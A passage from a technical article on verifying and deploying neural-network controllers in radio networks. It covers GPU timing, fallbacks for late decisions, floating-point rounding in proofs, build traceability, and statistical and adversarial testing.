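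Scheduling priority matters as much as the calculations. When four other busy programs shared the core under ordinary scheduling, one network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. With real-time priority, the network missed none, and its slowest response took 343 µs of the 1,000 µs available.

### Why a shared GPU is harder

A GPU runs a network as a series of small programs called kernels, which the main processor normally launches through a driver. *RTGPU* (2025), a survey of real-time computing on GPUs, lists the main obstacles to predictable timing: kernels can't be interrupted once they start, their launch delays vary, and they compete for memory and other resources. Manufacturers also disclose little about how the hardware chooses the next kernel. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) derives worst-case bounds for groups of kernels that depend on one another, but notes that this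 secrecy makes timing bounds more pessimistic.

Response-time analysis accounts for work that can't be interrupted by adding a blocking term B to the right-hand side of the equation. If the 120 µs inference may first have to wait for a 200 µs kernel from a less important program, its response-time bound rises from 220 to 620 µs, so it is no longer guaranteed to finish within its 500 µs slot.

In the fusion tests, an NVIDIA A100 ran all the small and medium-sized networks together without missing a deadline. After the team added two large networks, 8.8% of the runs scheduled at 1,000 per second were late, even when the small networks had priority. Merging all networks with the same rate into one program prevented the late runs, but the fastest group then took 823 µs of the 1,000 µs available.

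Giving a GPU less work can also make it miss deadlines. When Chen, Byun and colleagues moved the small networks to an ordinary core, the GPU sometimes had so little to do that it lowered its clock speed. One of the large networks then missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines, 104 of them at the lower speed. It had missed none while the GPU was busier. Testing each network alone and adding up the results would not reveal this fault.

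How programs share the GPU can affect running time more than what they compute. In tests by Villa and colleagues, the power calculation took 36 µs when its kernels could run alongside the base station's, and 502 µs when the GPU alternated between the two programs. It took 41 µs when the GPU was split into separate partitions. Partitioning also isolated the dApp's memory and computing units, so it is the better starting point for a timing guarantee.

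Another remedy removes the main processor from the loop. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) start a GPU program once, and it then checks for new sensor data, processes them and writes the output by itself. In a camera application, this cut the variation in software processing time from 1.70 to 0.01 ms. These figures are measurements, not worst-case bounds, but a fixed loop of kernels is much easier to analyse than a stream of driver calls.

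Many controllers don't need a GPU. In 99% of cycles, the smallest fusion network produced its output within 3.6 µs on one ordinary CPU core and within 28 µs on the A100 GPU. The CPU core was faster for every network of up to 185,000 weights, and the CMARS slicing networks have only a few thousand.

### Latencies measured in radio systems

Published timings for radio control and reception have improved quickly, though few describe the slowest cases:

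| Function | Typical time | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-sharing dApp, whole loop | 400 µs (average) | Below 450 µs |
| Power-measuring dApp, whole loop | 122.5 µs (median) | 149 µs (P99.9) |
| Neural equaliser on a live cell | 45 to 52 µs (median) | Not reported |
| Reference GPU receiver, 51 resource blocks | 82 µs (median) | 112 µs (P99.9) |
| Reference GPU receiver, 273 resource blocks | 272 µs (median) | 523 µs (P99.9) |

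The first row comes from *dApps*, the second from Villa and colleagues, and the rest from O'Shea and colleagues. An equaliser corrects the distortion a signal picks up in transit. The reference receiver is a stand-in with the same interface as a neural receiver, and it ran alone on the GPU during the test. It met its 150 µs budget on the narrow channel but missed it by a wide margin on the full 100 MHz channel.

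Full neural receivers need more computation. *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (2026) reports processing times well above a 1 ms slot on an older workstation GPU, even when the processing of successive slots overlaps. According to the paper, larger multi-antenna models are likely to have even less timing margin.

Some of the most encouraging results don't include timing figures. *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase in the uplink rate around a corridor corner from 4.1 to 16.2 Mb/s, and leaves reducing latency further to future work. Deutsche Telekom reports 10% to 15% more uplink throughput from a neural channel estimator in laboratory tests with Nokia and NVIDIA. Good throughput suggests that the receiver kept up most of the time. That is enough for a video call, but it doesn't show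 that the receiver would meet a hard deadline every time.

The path between a controller and the base station needs the same scrutiny. O'Shea and colleagues sent the same scheduling request, which needed an answer within 100 µs, over several paths. SCTP and ZeroMQ are common ways of passing messages between programs.

| Path | P99.9, idle computer | P99.9, live cell | Late, live cell |
|---|---|---|---|
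| Direct call inside the base station's program | 0.29 µs | 5.22 µs | Not stated |
| Shared memory, with a core that does nothing but wait | 0.94 µs | 16.8 µs | 0.04% |
| SCTP messages | 15.6 µs | 181 µs | 0.35% |
| ZeroMQ messages | 21.3 µs | 787 µs | 0.69% |

On the idle computer, every path appears to answer in time. With one request per slot, the live-cell figure for SCTP would mean seven late answers a second. That cell served only three phones, so a busy one would probably have more. Direct calls are the fastest, but they run third-party code inside the base station's program, where a crash or a bad write can take down the cell.

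### What to do with a late decision

A system that can miss a deadline needs a rule for what happens next. It can hold the last action, skip the action for that cycle, or use the output of a fallback controller.

Holding the last action when a decision is late, as the base station does with its division of blocks, can violate the specification. Suppose the slicing controller gave the low-delay slice 3 blocks while its queue was empty, and the next decision is late. If 5,000 bytes have arrived since, the specification requires at least 10 blocks. The cell then violates this requirement even if the network provably satisfies it for every input, because the action in force was computed from an old input. Enforcing a minimum number of blocks in the base station itself would prevent this.

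*The OCUDU dApp Platform* (O'Shea, Pennybacker and Kharchenko, 2026) describes a fallback that takes no extra time when it is needed. The base station's scheduler makes its conventional decision first and only then calls the dApp for a recommendation. It keeps the conventional decision if too little of the 100 µs remains to make the call, if the recommendation arrives late, or if the deadline passes while it is applying changes, in which case it undoes them.

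Receivers on the same platform follow a different rule, because nobody can safely cancel a kernel that is already in the GPU's queue. The base station uses a late result and records the delay. After eight misses in a row, it switches to the conventional receiver. A receiver that was late seven times out of every eight would never trigger the switch. The platform recorded more than 260,000 runs of the neural equaliser without a fallback, but some of those runs could still have been late.

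### Misses and delay in the safety proof

A more useful guarantee is that at most m deadlines are missed in any K consecutive periods. Control engineers call this kind of guarantee weakly hard. It limits the pattern of misses as well as the rate, and whether a control loop stays safe often depends on the pattern.

The buffer from the previous section shows why. It holds 100 packets, and up to 20 arrive after the controller has sent some. Suppose a late decision means that nothing leaves in that step. Let the controller send at least 30 packets whenever more than 60 are waiting, and assume at most one miss in any three steps. If the buffer starts with at most 80 packets, then:

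- while decisions are on time, it stays at 80 or below, since a count of up to 60 can grow by at most 20 and a larger one shrinks by at least 10;
- a miss can raise it to 100;
- the two punctual decisions that must follow bring it back to at most 90 and then at most 80, before another miss can occur.

The buffer never overflows if late decisions are spaced far enough apart, even if they make up a third of the total. But if the controller is late just twice a year, in consecutive steps, the packet count can go from 80 to 100 to 120, and packets are lost. Many more would be lost in a run of 16 misses like the one Kang observed.

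The proof must account for delay even when the controller meets every deadline. The original buffer rule was to send at least 20 packets whenever 80 or more are waiting. With 79 waiting, the controller may send nothing, and the count can reach 99. Without delay, the next decision sees the 99 packets and sends 20. If each action takes effect one step late, the action applied at that step is still based on the count of 79, so nothing leaves, 20 more packets arrive, and the buffer would need room for 119. This can happen even though the network's weights and outputs are the ones the proof covered. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 packets repairs the proof, provided that the buffer starts with at most 80.

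In general, the engineer treats the action that is waiting to take effect as part of the state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), u(t+1) = π(x(t)).

Reachable sets and barrier certificates work on the pair (x, u) as they did on x alone. Each further step of delay adds another stored action, and the analysis gets harder as the number of variables grows. To cover missed deadlines, the state also needs a counter of recent misses. Holding each finished action until the next step begins helps by making the delay constant. The controller then reacts slightly later on average, but its real timing matches the model as long as the worst-case response time fits within the step.

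### Making the network fit

If the bound exceeds the budget, the easiest fix may be a better compiler. In the fusion tests, the same network of 745,000 weights took 1,234 µs on a single core with the laboratory's usual compiler and 96 µs with another (both at the 99th percentile).

The next thing to try is a smaller network, which may reduce reward as little as it did with Pensieve. In radio receivers, a smaller network is more likely to hurt performance. In *Sionna Research Kit* (2025), the signal quality a neural receiver needs to keep block errors at 10% depends on how many layers it has time to run.

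Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. Its main benefit is often less time spent moving data. In *An End-to-End DNN Inference Framework for the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic MPSoC* (2025), the first layer of a small network takes 323 µs on a specialised chip, including 192 µs to fetch the weights and 29 µs for the arithmetic. Halving the size of the weights could therefore save up to 96 µs, while doubling the speed of the arithmetic would save less than 15 µs.

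Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Removing scattered weights rarely saves time, because ordinary matrix routines still multiply by the zeros left behind. Removing whole neurons is more likely to help because it makes the matrices smaller. The number of operations is a poor guide to the time saved. Lee, Choi and Park (2026), in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices*, compared ten image networks on an embedded computer and found that this count has limited value for estimating inference time, since it leaves out other work on the data between layers. After pruning or quantisation, the engineer has to derive or measure the timing bound again and, as after retraining, recheck the safety proof.

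Finally, the system can limit the network to work it can finish in time. The OCUDU platform uses a GPU receiver only for channel widths at which that receiver has passed timing tests, and sends wider transmissions to the conventional receiver.

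## Checking that the deployed program matches the verified network

The overflow proof requires the controller to send at least 20 packets whenever 80 or more are waiting. Suppose a verifier has proved this, and in one of those states the network's output is exactly 20. The program in the base station computes the same sums with rounded numbers and gets 19.999998, the nearest single-precision number below 20. It then drops the fraction, because the controller can only send whole packets, and the controller sends 19. If the buffer is full and 20 packets arrive, it overflows.

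Most verifiers miss rounding errors in the controller because they analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume this. PyRAT allows for rounding in its own calculations, which is a separate problem from rounding in the controller. The running program can also differ from the verified network because engineers have quantised the weights or a compiler has reordered the sums.

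### Rounding and the order of operations

A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2^53 it can represent only even integers. A program that computes 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right rounds the first sum back to 2^53 and gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives this example and a similar one in which the precision changes the result, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

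Every neuron adds up many products, and a program can add them in many orders. A compiler may regroup a sum to use faster instructions, and a GPU may combine partial sums in a different order on each run. The same weights and input can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, or on two runs on the same machine. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and still be unsound for the deployed one.

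The size of the error depends on the number format. In Murray's error model, a sum of n products is wrong by at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) · (sum of the products' absolute values),

plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero. This holds for any order of addition. The constant u is 2^-24 in single precision and 2^-11 in half precision, so for 32 products the factor is about 0.0002% or 1.6%. Single-precision errors matter mainly when two scores are almost equal. In a slicing controller with 30 levels, those two scores may belong to 3 blocks and 29.

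Murray tested whether such rounding errors can cause a formally verified certifier that assumes exact arithmetic to issue false guarantees. For three image classifiers in single precision, a search found false guarantees only when the permitted change to the input was between 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. A separate search around ordinary test images found none at the usual limits of 0.141 to 0.3. In half precision, false guarantees appeared at changes of up to 9 × 10^-3. Single-precision rounding will therefore probably not invalidate a proof with a comfortable margin, but it may invalidate one with no margin.

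Quantisation, which saves time by moving less data, causes much larger errors. If weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/128, each can change by up to 1/256, so a score computed from 32 inputs between 0 and 1 can change by up to 0.125. The engineer can eliminate this part of the error by giving the verifier the rounded weights, which leaves only the rounding of intermediate results.

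### The competition's rule on tolerance

The organisers of VNN-COMP have to decide whether a reported counterexample is real, even though every computer they could check it on also rounds. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small amount. In the earlier example with two neurons, y ≤ 2 holds for all inputs between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x1 = 1.00005, for which y is 2.0001. The organisers could then count both this counterexample and another tool's proof that y ≤ 2 as correct.

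In 2026 the input had to lie inside the permitted region, with no tolerance. The organisers ran the network on it with fixed software versions (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12) on an ordinary processor. A counterexample earned full points if the output violated the property or came within 10^-4 of violating it, but only an exact violation counted against tools that had reported a proof.

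Ladner and colleagues call this rule a compromise. It stops the tolerance from enlarging the input region or overturning a correct proof, and it doesn't penalize tools for small numerical differences. However, the reference run also rounds its numbers, so a borderline counterexample could pass with one version of the software and fail with another. An engineer checking a safety requirement should be stricter than the competition and treat a near miss as a failure, since the deployed program's output may fall on either side of the limit.

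### Adding an error bound to the proof

If the deployed output can differ from the exact one by at most δ, the engineer can prove a stricter requirement about the exact network. For the buffer, this is

N(x) − δ ≥ 20 whenever 80 or more packets are waiting,

where N(x) is the network's output. If the program drops fractions, proving N(x) ≥ 21 leaves enough room for both the rounding and the dropped fraction.

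In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) add such bounds to VerSAILLE, the method that reuses proven control envelopes. They first check that the envelope can tolerate errors. For example, a robot that can only move towards a wall has one safe speed at the wall, which is zero, so the slightest error there causes a collision. Braking earlier only delays the problem, because small errors can still carry the robot to the wall. Letting the robot reverse solves this. A published envelope for cruise control had a similar fault, because it relied on the car braking with exactly its maximum force. A radio cell that can send at most 20 packets per step would have the same fault, since it could never send 21.

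Once the envelope and the network pass with the error included, the tool Daisy generates a fixed-point program whose error stays within δ. A fixed-point number is an integer that counts steps of a fixed size. With k binary digits after the point, dropping the remaining digits causes an error of at most 2^-k. Integer additions give the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the available range.

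| Controller | Verification, exact arithmetic | Verification with errors | Code generation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous action | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 cycles |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 579 cycles |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 655 cycles |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 656 cycles |

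At 100 MHz, 656 cycles take 6.6 µs. The aircraft networks, the two that VerSAILLE had already proved safe in exact arithmetic, needed 42-bit numbers to stay within their error bound, more than the 32 bits of single precision. A looser error bound can save time. For the simple robot, permitting an error of 0.25 cut the word length from 32 bits to at most 17 and the running time from 68 cycles to 30.

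When a controller chooses among separate actions, rounding can still change its choice, but the proof shows that whichever action results is safe. A slicing controller needs this kind of guarantee.

Nexus, presented in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (Harikishan, 2024), applies the same idea to reachable sets. It first computes which states the closed loop can reach if every action may be off by up to a set amount, then generates fixed-point code whose error stays within that amount. Of 12 benchmarks, Nexus proved 7 safe with an error of up to 0.001 and 8 with an error of up to 0.00001. These guarantees cover a limited time, whereas those of Teuber and colleagues have no time limit.

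### Certifying the floating-point program

Murray's certifier keeps floating-point numbers and accounts for their rounding. For a network that picks the highest score, it checks for each competing choice that

m − L·ε − E > 0.

Here m is the winning score's lead, L limits how fast that lead can change, ε is the permitted change to the input, and E bounds the rounding errors at the original and changed inputs. The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after seconds to minutes of preparation for each network.

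The drawback is fewer guarantees. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the share of certified test images fell from 95.7% to 95.5%. On a harder image task it fell from 46% to 19%, and using measurements from a double-precision run raised it to 33%. The method certifies nothing in half precision. Murray proved the theory with a proof checker, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

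The method also covers only small changes around one input at a time, so it can't prove a rule such as "at least 10 blocks" for a whole operating range. Other floating-point verifiers can check more general properties but have mostly handled small networks. One benchmark for them includes networks with up to 170,000 weights, and Murray reports that they solve few of its queries. The CMARS slicing networks are far smaller, so these tools may be worth trying on them.

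### Verifying the integer network directly

If the deployed network uses only integers, a verifier can analyse those exact operations and needs no error bound. This is difficult because an 8-bit neuron's output changes in up to 256 small steps, so the two straight pieces of a ReLU no longer describe it. Teuber and colleagues note that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They also point out that work on verifying these networks typically covers single decisions rather than closed loops.

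If the program has very few inputs, the engineer can run it on every combination of input values. Three 8-bit inputs have 16.8 million combinations, which take 17 seconds at a million runs per second. Five 8-bit inputs take about 13 days at the same rate.

Each method is valid only on hardware that meets its assumptions:

| Method | Main cost | Assumptions about the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Error bound in the proof (Teuber and colleagues, Nexus) | A stricter requirement and hours of code generation | Errors stay within the bound, and the synthesis tool translates the fixed-point code faithfully |
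| Floating-point certification (Murray) | Fewer guarantees, each around one input | Standard rounding to the nearest number, with no fused operations or special accelerator arithmetic |
| Integer verification | Computation that can grow very quickly | Word lengths, rounding and overflow behave exactly as in the model |

Some software replaces extremely small numbers with zero, which also departs from the standard rules. Murray avoided TensorFlow for this reason. An extension of the theory covers this behaviour but has not yet been machine-checked.

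### The code around the network

A controller also contains ordinary code that scales its inputs, converts units and limits its outputs. Suppose this code divides the queue length by 100,000 bytes, so that 5,000 waiting bytes become an input of 0.05, and a verifier has proved that the network reserves at least 10 blocks for that input. If a software update starts reporting the queue in kilobytes, the same code produces 0.00005, the input for an almost empty queue. The network may then reserve 3 blocks without violating anything the verifier proved.

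Output limits can fail too. A rule that guarantees 10 blocks has no effect if a later rule shrinks all the slices to fit the cell. Missing data may make the network output NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number". In C, the expression `x < 20 ? 20 : x` then returns NaN instead of 20, because `NaN < 20` is false.

Part of this code can go into the network proof. Dividing by a constant is another layer, and a minimum of 20 can be written as 20 + ReLU(x − 20). The specification can then use bytes and packets directly. Ladner and colleagues describe a similar approach in VNN-COMP's power-flow benchmark, where the network file includes the evaluation of the grid's physical constraints. The engineer still has to show that the deployed code does what these extra layers do.

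Proofs about code used to take a great deal of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 3 person-years for the C compiler CompCert and 20 for the operating system kernel seL4. In May 2026, Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* still described verified code as too expensive for most production software.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Errors in Software"), Anthropic's model Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The proofs are about compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They cover only single-threaded programs for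 RISC-V processors in a model of Linux.

The kilobyte mistake would pass such a proof because it never causes a crash. To catch it, someone has to write down the intended rule, in this case that the input equals the number of waiting bytes divided by 100,000. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), in a test of AI bug-finding methods, informal correctness proofs by Claude Mythos 5 exposed all 21 known logic bugs when researchers supplied the broken rule, but only 8 when the model had to infer it. Some newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code, so memory may have helped. Informal proofs are weaker than machine-checked ones, but they take little effort as a first check on a short scaling routine.

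### Tying a proof to one build

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. With hashes and a few other records, an engineer can connect a proof to the program that is actually running:

1. Hash the weights file that the verifier read and the one in the deployed package. If they differ, for example after quantisation, the engineer needs an error bound or a new proof.
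2. Record the hash of the specification, the verifier's version and settings, and the hash of any proof certificate.
3. Record the source code revision, the compiler version and all compiler options. "Fast math" options, for instance, can reorder sums and replace very small numbers with zero.
4. Fix the versions of libraries and drivers, as VNN-COMP does for its reference runs.
5. Build the program twice on separate machines and compare the hashes of the results. Then compare that hash with the installed program's.
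6. Record the processor model, number format and rounding mode, and check them against the assumptions of the proof.
7. Replay stored test vectors on the real hardware, from raw measurements to final actions. Include the edges of the input region, states with nearly equal scores, old counterexamples and missing values. Fixed-point outputs should match bit for bit, and floating-point outputs should stay within the error bound.
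8. Check the hashes again at every start and replay a few vectors. If anything differs, keep the fallback controller in charge until an engineer has repeated the affected checks.

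## Testing and statistical evidence where proof is out of reach

A closed-loop proof needs exact plant equations. Engineers who lack them can still run the controller in a simulator or on a live network and count how often it violates the specification. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, how the engineers chose them, and how closely they resemble the conditions in which the controller will operate.

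### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a test of length n would finish without a failure less than one time in twenty. A single failure raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

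To show that the slicing controller violates its specification in fewer than 1 in 100,000 decisions, an engineer needs 300,000 decisions without a failure. At one decision every 250 ms, that takes about 21 hours. This test is easy to run, but a controller that passes it could still fail three or four times a day. Showing a rate below one failure a year would take three years. Showing a rate below 10^-9 per hour, the usual target for catastrophic failures in civil aviation, would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

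### Why successive decisions are not independent

The 21-hour figure assumes that decisions are independent. In a closed loop, the queue the controller observes changes little in a quarter of a second, so a state that triggers one bad decision will probably trigger another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that a system's inputs follow a path, which tends to stay in a region where the software fails once it enters one. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next failure more likely.

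A better unit is a whole episode that starts afresh with newly drawn traffic. Suppose the 300,000 decisions come from 300 independent episodes of 1,000 decisions each. If none of these contains a failure, the true share of episodes with a failure could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. The failure rate could then again be 1 in 100,000 decisions if each bad episode contains one failure, but 1 in 100 if every decision in a bad episode fails. A live test may contain even fewer independent episodes, because 21 hours in one cell include only one evening peak.

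Salako and Zhao also found that a test with no failures sometimes justifies less confidence than a test with a few. A clean record is consistent with a reliable controller, but also with one that rarely fails but then fails many times in a row. A few isolated failures would be evidence against such clustering.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a set of recorded episodes into a limit for the next one. Suppose an engineer records the longest queue in each of n episodes and accepts an error probability α. The limit is the k-th smallest of these values, where

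k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 99 episodes and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest value is 82 packets, the queue in the next episode will stay at or below 82 packets with a probability of at least 95%. This holds if the new episode comes from the same source as the others, because it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking and has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

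The method works for any controller and any distribution of queue lengths, but it assumes that the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive decisions from one run break this assumption, and so does a change of controller, because the new controller leads the cell into different states.

The 95% is also an average over all episodes and all possible sets of recordings. For one particular set of 99, the true figure may be a few percentage points lower. If a stadium next to the cell empties in 4% of episodes, the limit could fail every time that happens without violating the guarantee. The method still requires at least 99,999 episodes to give a finite limit with an error probability of 1 in 100,000.

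### The argument of 1993

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot show that failure rates are low enough for the most critical systems. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a test of one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure. With 10,000 copies on test, it would take 114 years.

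Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed bugs as they appeared and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from six experimental programs. In one of them, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the predicted failure rate was low enough, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior belief may conclude from a time t0 without failure. The probability of surviving a further time t is

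R(t) = t0/(t0 + t).

Without prior belief about a system's reliability, 1,000 failure-free hours of testing give a probability of only one half that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. A good development record adds little confidence. If the same method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the probability that the next one succeeds is 11/12, or 92%, again without prior belief. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may differ from the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a rate of 10^-9 failures per hour leaves a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the 10^-9 target is not excessive.

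*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western aviation authorities ask for evidence of good development practice and do not require statistics on design faults. The British nuclear regulator also wants independent evidence, including statistical tests, but usually for systems with less extreme individual targets.

### Prior evidence

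One reply to the 1993 argument is that an engineer who has proved properties of the network and bounded its timing has grounds for some confidence before testing begins. The engineer can then use Bayes' theorem to combine that confidence with the test results. But the theorem needs a complete prior probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε. The method then finds the distribution that fits this statement and leads to the lowest final confidence. For a test of n trials without failure and a required rate p above ε, the result is

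confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. They set p to the rate of fatal events for American drivers, 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile, and ε to a hundredth of that. The miles needed for 95% confidence are:

| Starting point | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
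| Classical bound (3/n) | 275 million |
| 90% prior confidence that the rate is at most ε | 69 million |
| 10% prior confidence | 476 million |

Strong prior evidence therefore shortens the test by a factor of four, which is useful but far short of the factor of thousands that a 10^-9 target would require. The statement about ε also can't support any claim stricter than ε, however long the test runs.

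The same mathematics gives the number of further clean miles needed after retraining. Suppose the first version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the developer is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The 80% figure is higher than the first version's 69 million because believing that the new version is probably no worse is a weaker starting point than the original belief about the rate itself.

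A change of environment has a similar effect. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 clean scenarios in a new environment give 84.4% confidence that the failure rate is acceptable. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old environment raises this to 89.9%, and adding more beyond that makes little difference.

### Accelerated testing

The other reply is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli thought this would help only with systems that receive inputs rarely, and pointed out that someone also has to judge whether each output is correct. Computers have since become much cheaper. Three billion hours of slicing contain 4.3 × 10^13 decisions, and a cluster simulating a million decisions a second would finish in 500 days.

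The result would then be only as good as the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulation had made much longer tests feasible, but argued that the limit was now how far the test equipment and the program that judges the outputs could be trusted. If the simulator leaves out a kind of radio interference that causes a failure once in a million hours, no number of runs will reveal that failure.

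Testers can also make dangerous situations more frequent. Mcity, a test centre at the University of Michigan, describes a simulation in which the vehicles around the test car learned only from moments that demand action, such as a driver running a red light. The test car then meets more of them in less time.

To recover the real failure rate from such a test, importance sampling gives each failure a weight. Suppose a stadium empties beside the railway in 1 of every 10,000 real episodes, and the simulator makes it happen in half of them. Each failure on such a night then counts as

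(1/10,000)/(1/2) = 1/5,000.

If 50 of 10,000 simulated episodes fail, all of them on stadium nights, the estimated rate is (50/10,000)/5,000, or one in a million. Ordinary simulation would produce an average of one failure per million episodes.

Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If 1 in 20 episodes takes the queue above 70 packets, 1 in 20 of those exceeds 85, and 1 in 20 of those overflows the queue at 100, the probability of an overflow is 1/8,000. Each stage needs only enough runs to estimate a probability of 1/20.

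*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that an adaptive form of importance sampling was accurate for probabilities between 10^-2 and 10^-5. The main danger is that the sampler misses one kind of failure entirely. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows this on a problem with three separate failure regions, where existing methods could miss the third and give a biased estimate. An engineer who had thought of stadium nights but not of an outage in a neighbouring cell would miss a kind of failure in the same way.

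### Searching for a failure

Falsification gives up on estimating a rate and simply tries to make the system fail. The searcher needs a score that shows how close a run came to a violation. If the specification says that the buffer must never exceed 100 packets, the score is

ρ = min over t of (100 − b(t)).

If a queue may hold at most 100 packets, a run that peaks at 93 scores 7, and a negative score is a violation. An optimiser changes the traffic to lower the score until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Signal temporal logic, a language for requirements about behaviour over time, provides such scores for more complicated rules, such as "after every burst, the queue falls below 20 packets within a second".

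The number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length, so it helps to rule out safe ones in advance. In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) compute bounds on the score for whole groups of runs, discard the groups that are certainly safe and search the rest. They report speeding up the search by up to 98.27% on a water tank and a car engine. The controllers were conventional programs, and the neural network modeled the plant.

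If the search finds nothing, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the optimiser did not draw its runs at random from real traffic.

### CCLab and the comparison with conventional controllers

The same kind of search can compare controllers. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) trained an adversary by reinforcement learning to find conditions in which a congestion controller performs badly. At each step the adversary observes the network and either distorts one of the controller's measurements or sets the link's capacity. The controller stays unchanged. Everything runs on an emulator, which sends real packets over artificial links.

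Chen and colleagues needed two attempts to set the adversary's goal. They first rewarded it for lowering the learned controllers' own reward, which combines speed and delay. It then lengthened the learned controllers' queues but made the conventional controllers send less, which shortened theirs, so the damage to the two groups could not be compared. In the final version, the adversary has to reduce the share of capacity used and is penalized if the queueing delay falls below its ordinary level. Without further limits, it switched the link between 1 and 96 Mb/s from one step to the next, which would defeat any controller, so they capped the average change per step at 48 Mb/s. Changes of that size are still harsh.

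In the first experiment, the adversary distorted measurements of the minimum round-trip time, which all four tested controllers use. With errors of up to 50%, capacity use fell by 15 percentage points for BBR and 11 for Vegas, both conventional algorithms, and by 8 for Orca and 3 for Canopy, both learned controllers. Errors of up to 5% had little effect on average but could still lengthen the longest delays. Orca's mean queueing delay rose only from 4.3 to 4.5 ms, while its 95th percentile rose from 12.5 to 19.0 ms.

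In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained one adversary against each of six controllers, kept the most harmful capacity pattern that each adversary found, and ran all six controllers on every pattern. The table compares the worst results with those on random patterns under the same limits:

| Controller | Capacity used, random | Capacity used, worst | Mean delay, random | Mean delay, worst |
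|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12.7 ms | 72.4 ms |
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 17.1 ms | 79.5 ms |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | 15.4 ms | 55.2 ms |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 75.7% | 12.3 ms | 51.3 ms |
| LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | 6.8 ms | 41.0 ms |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 2.2 ms | 26.3 ms |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers are more robust. This holds for capacity, where the learned controllers lost 12 and 7 points and the conventional ones lost 17 to 30. The researchers attribute the smaller losses to quicker reactions, since the learned controllers changed their sending window far more sharply.

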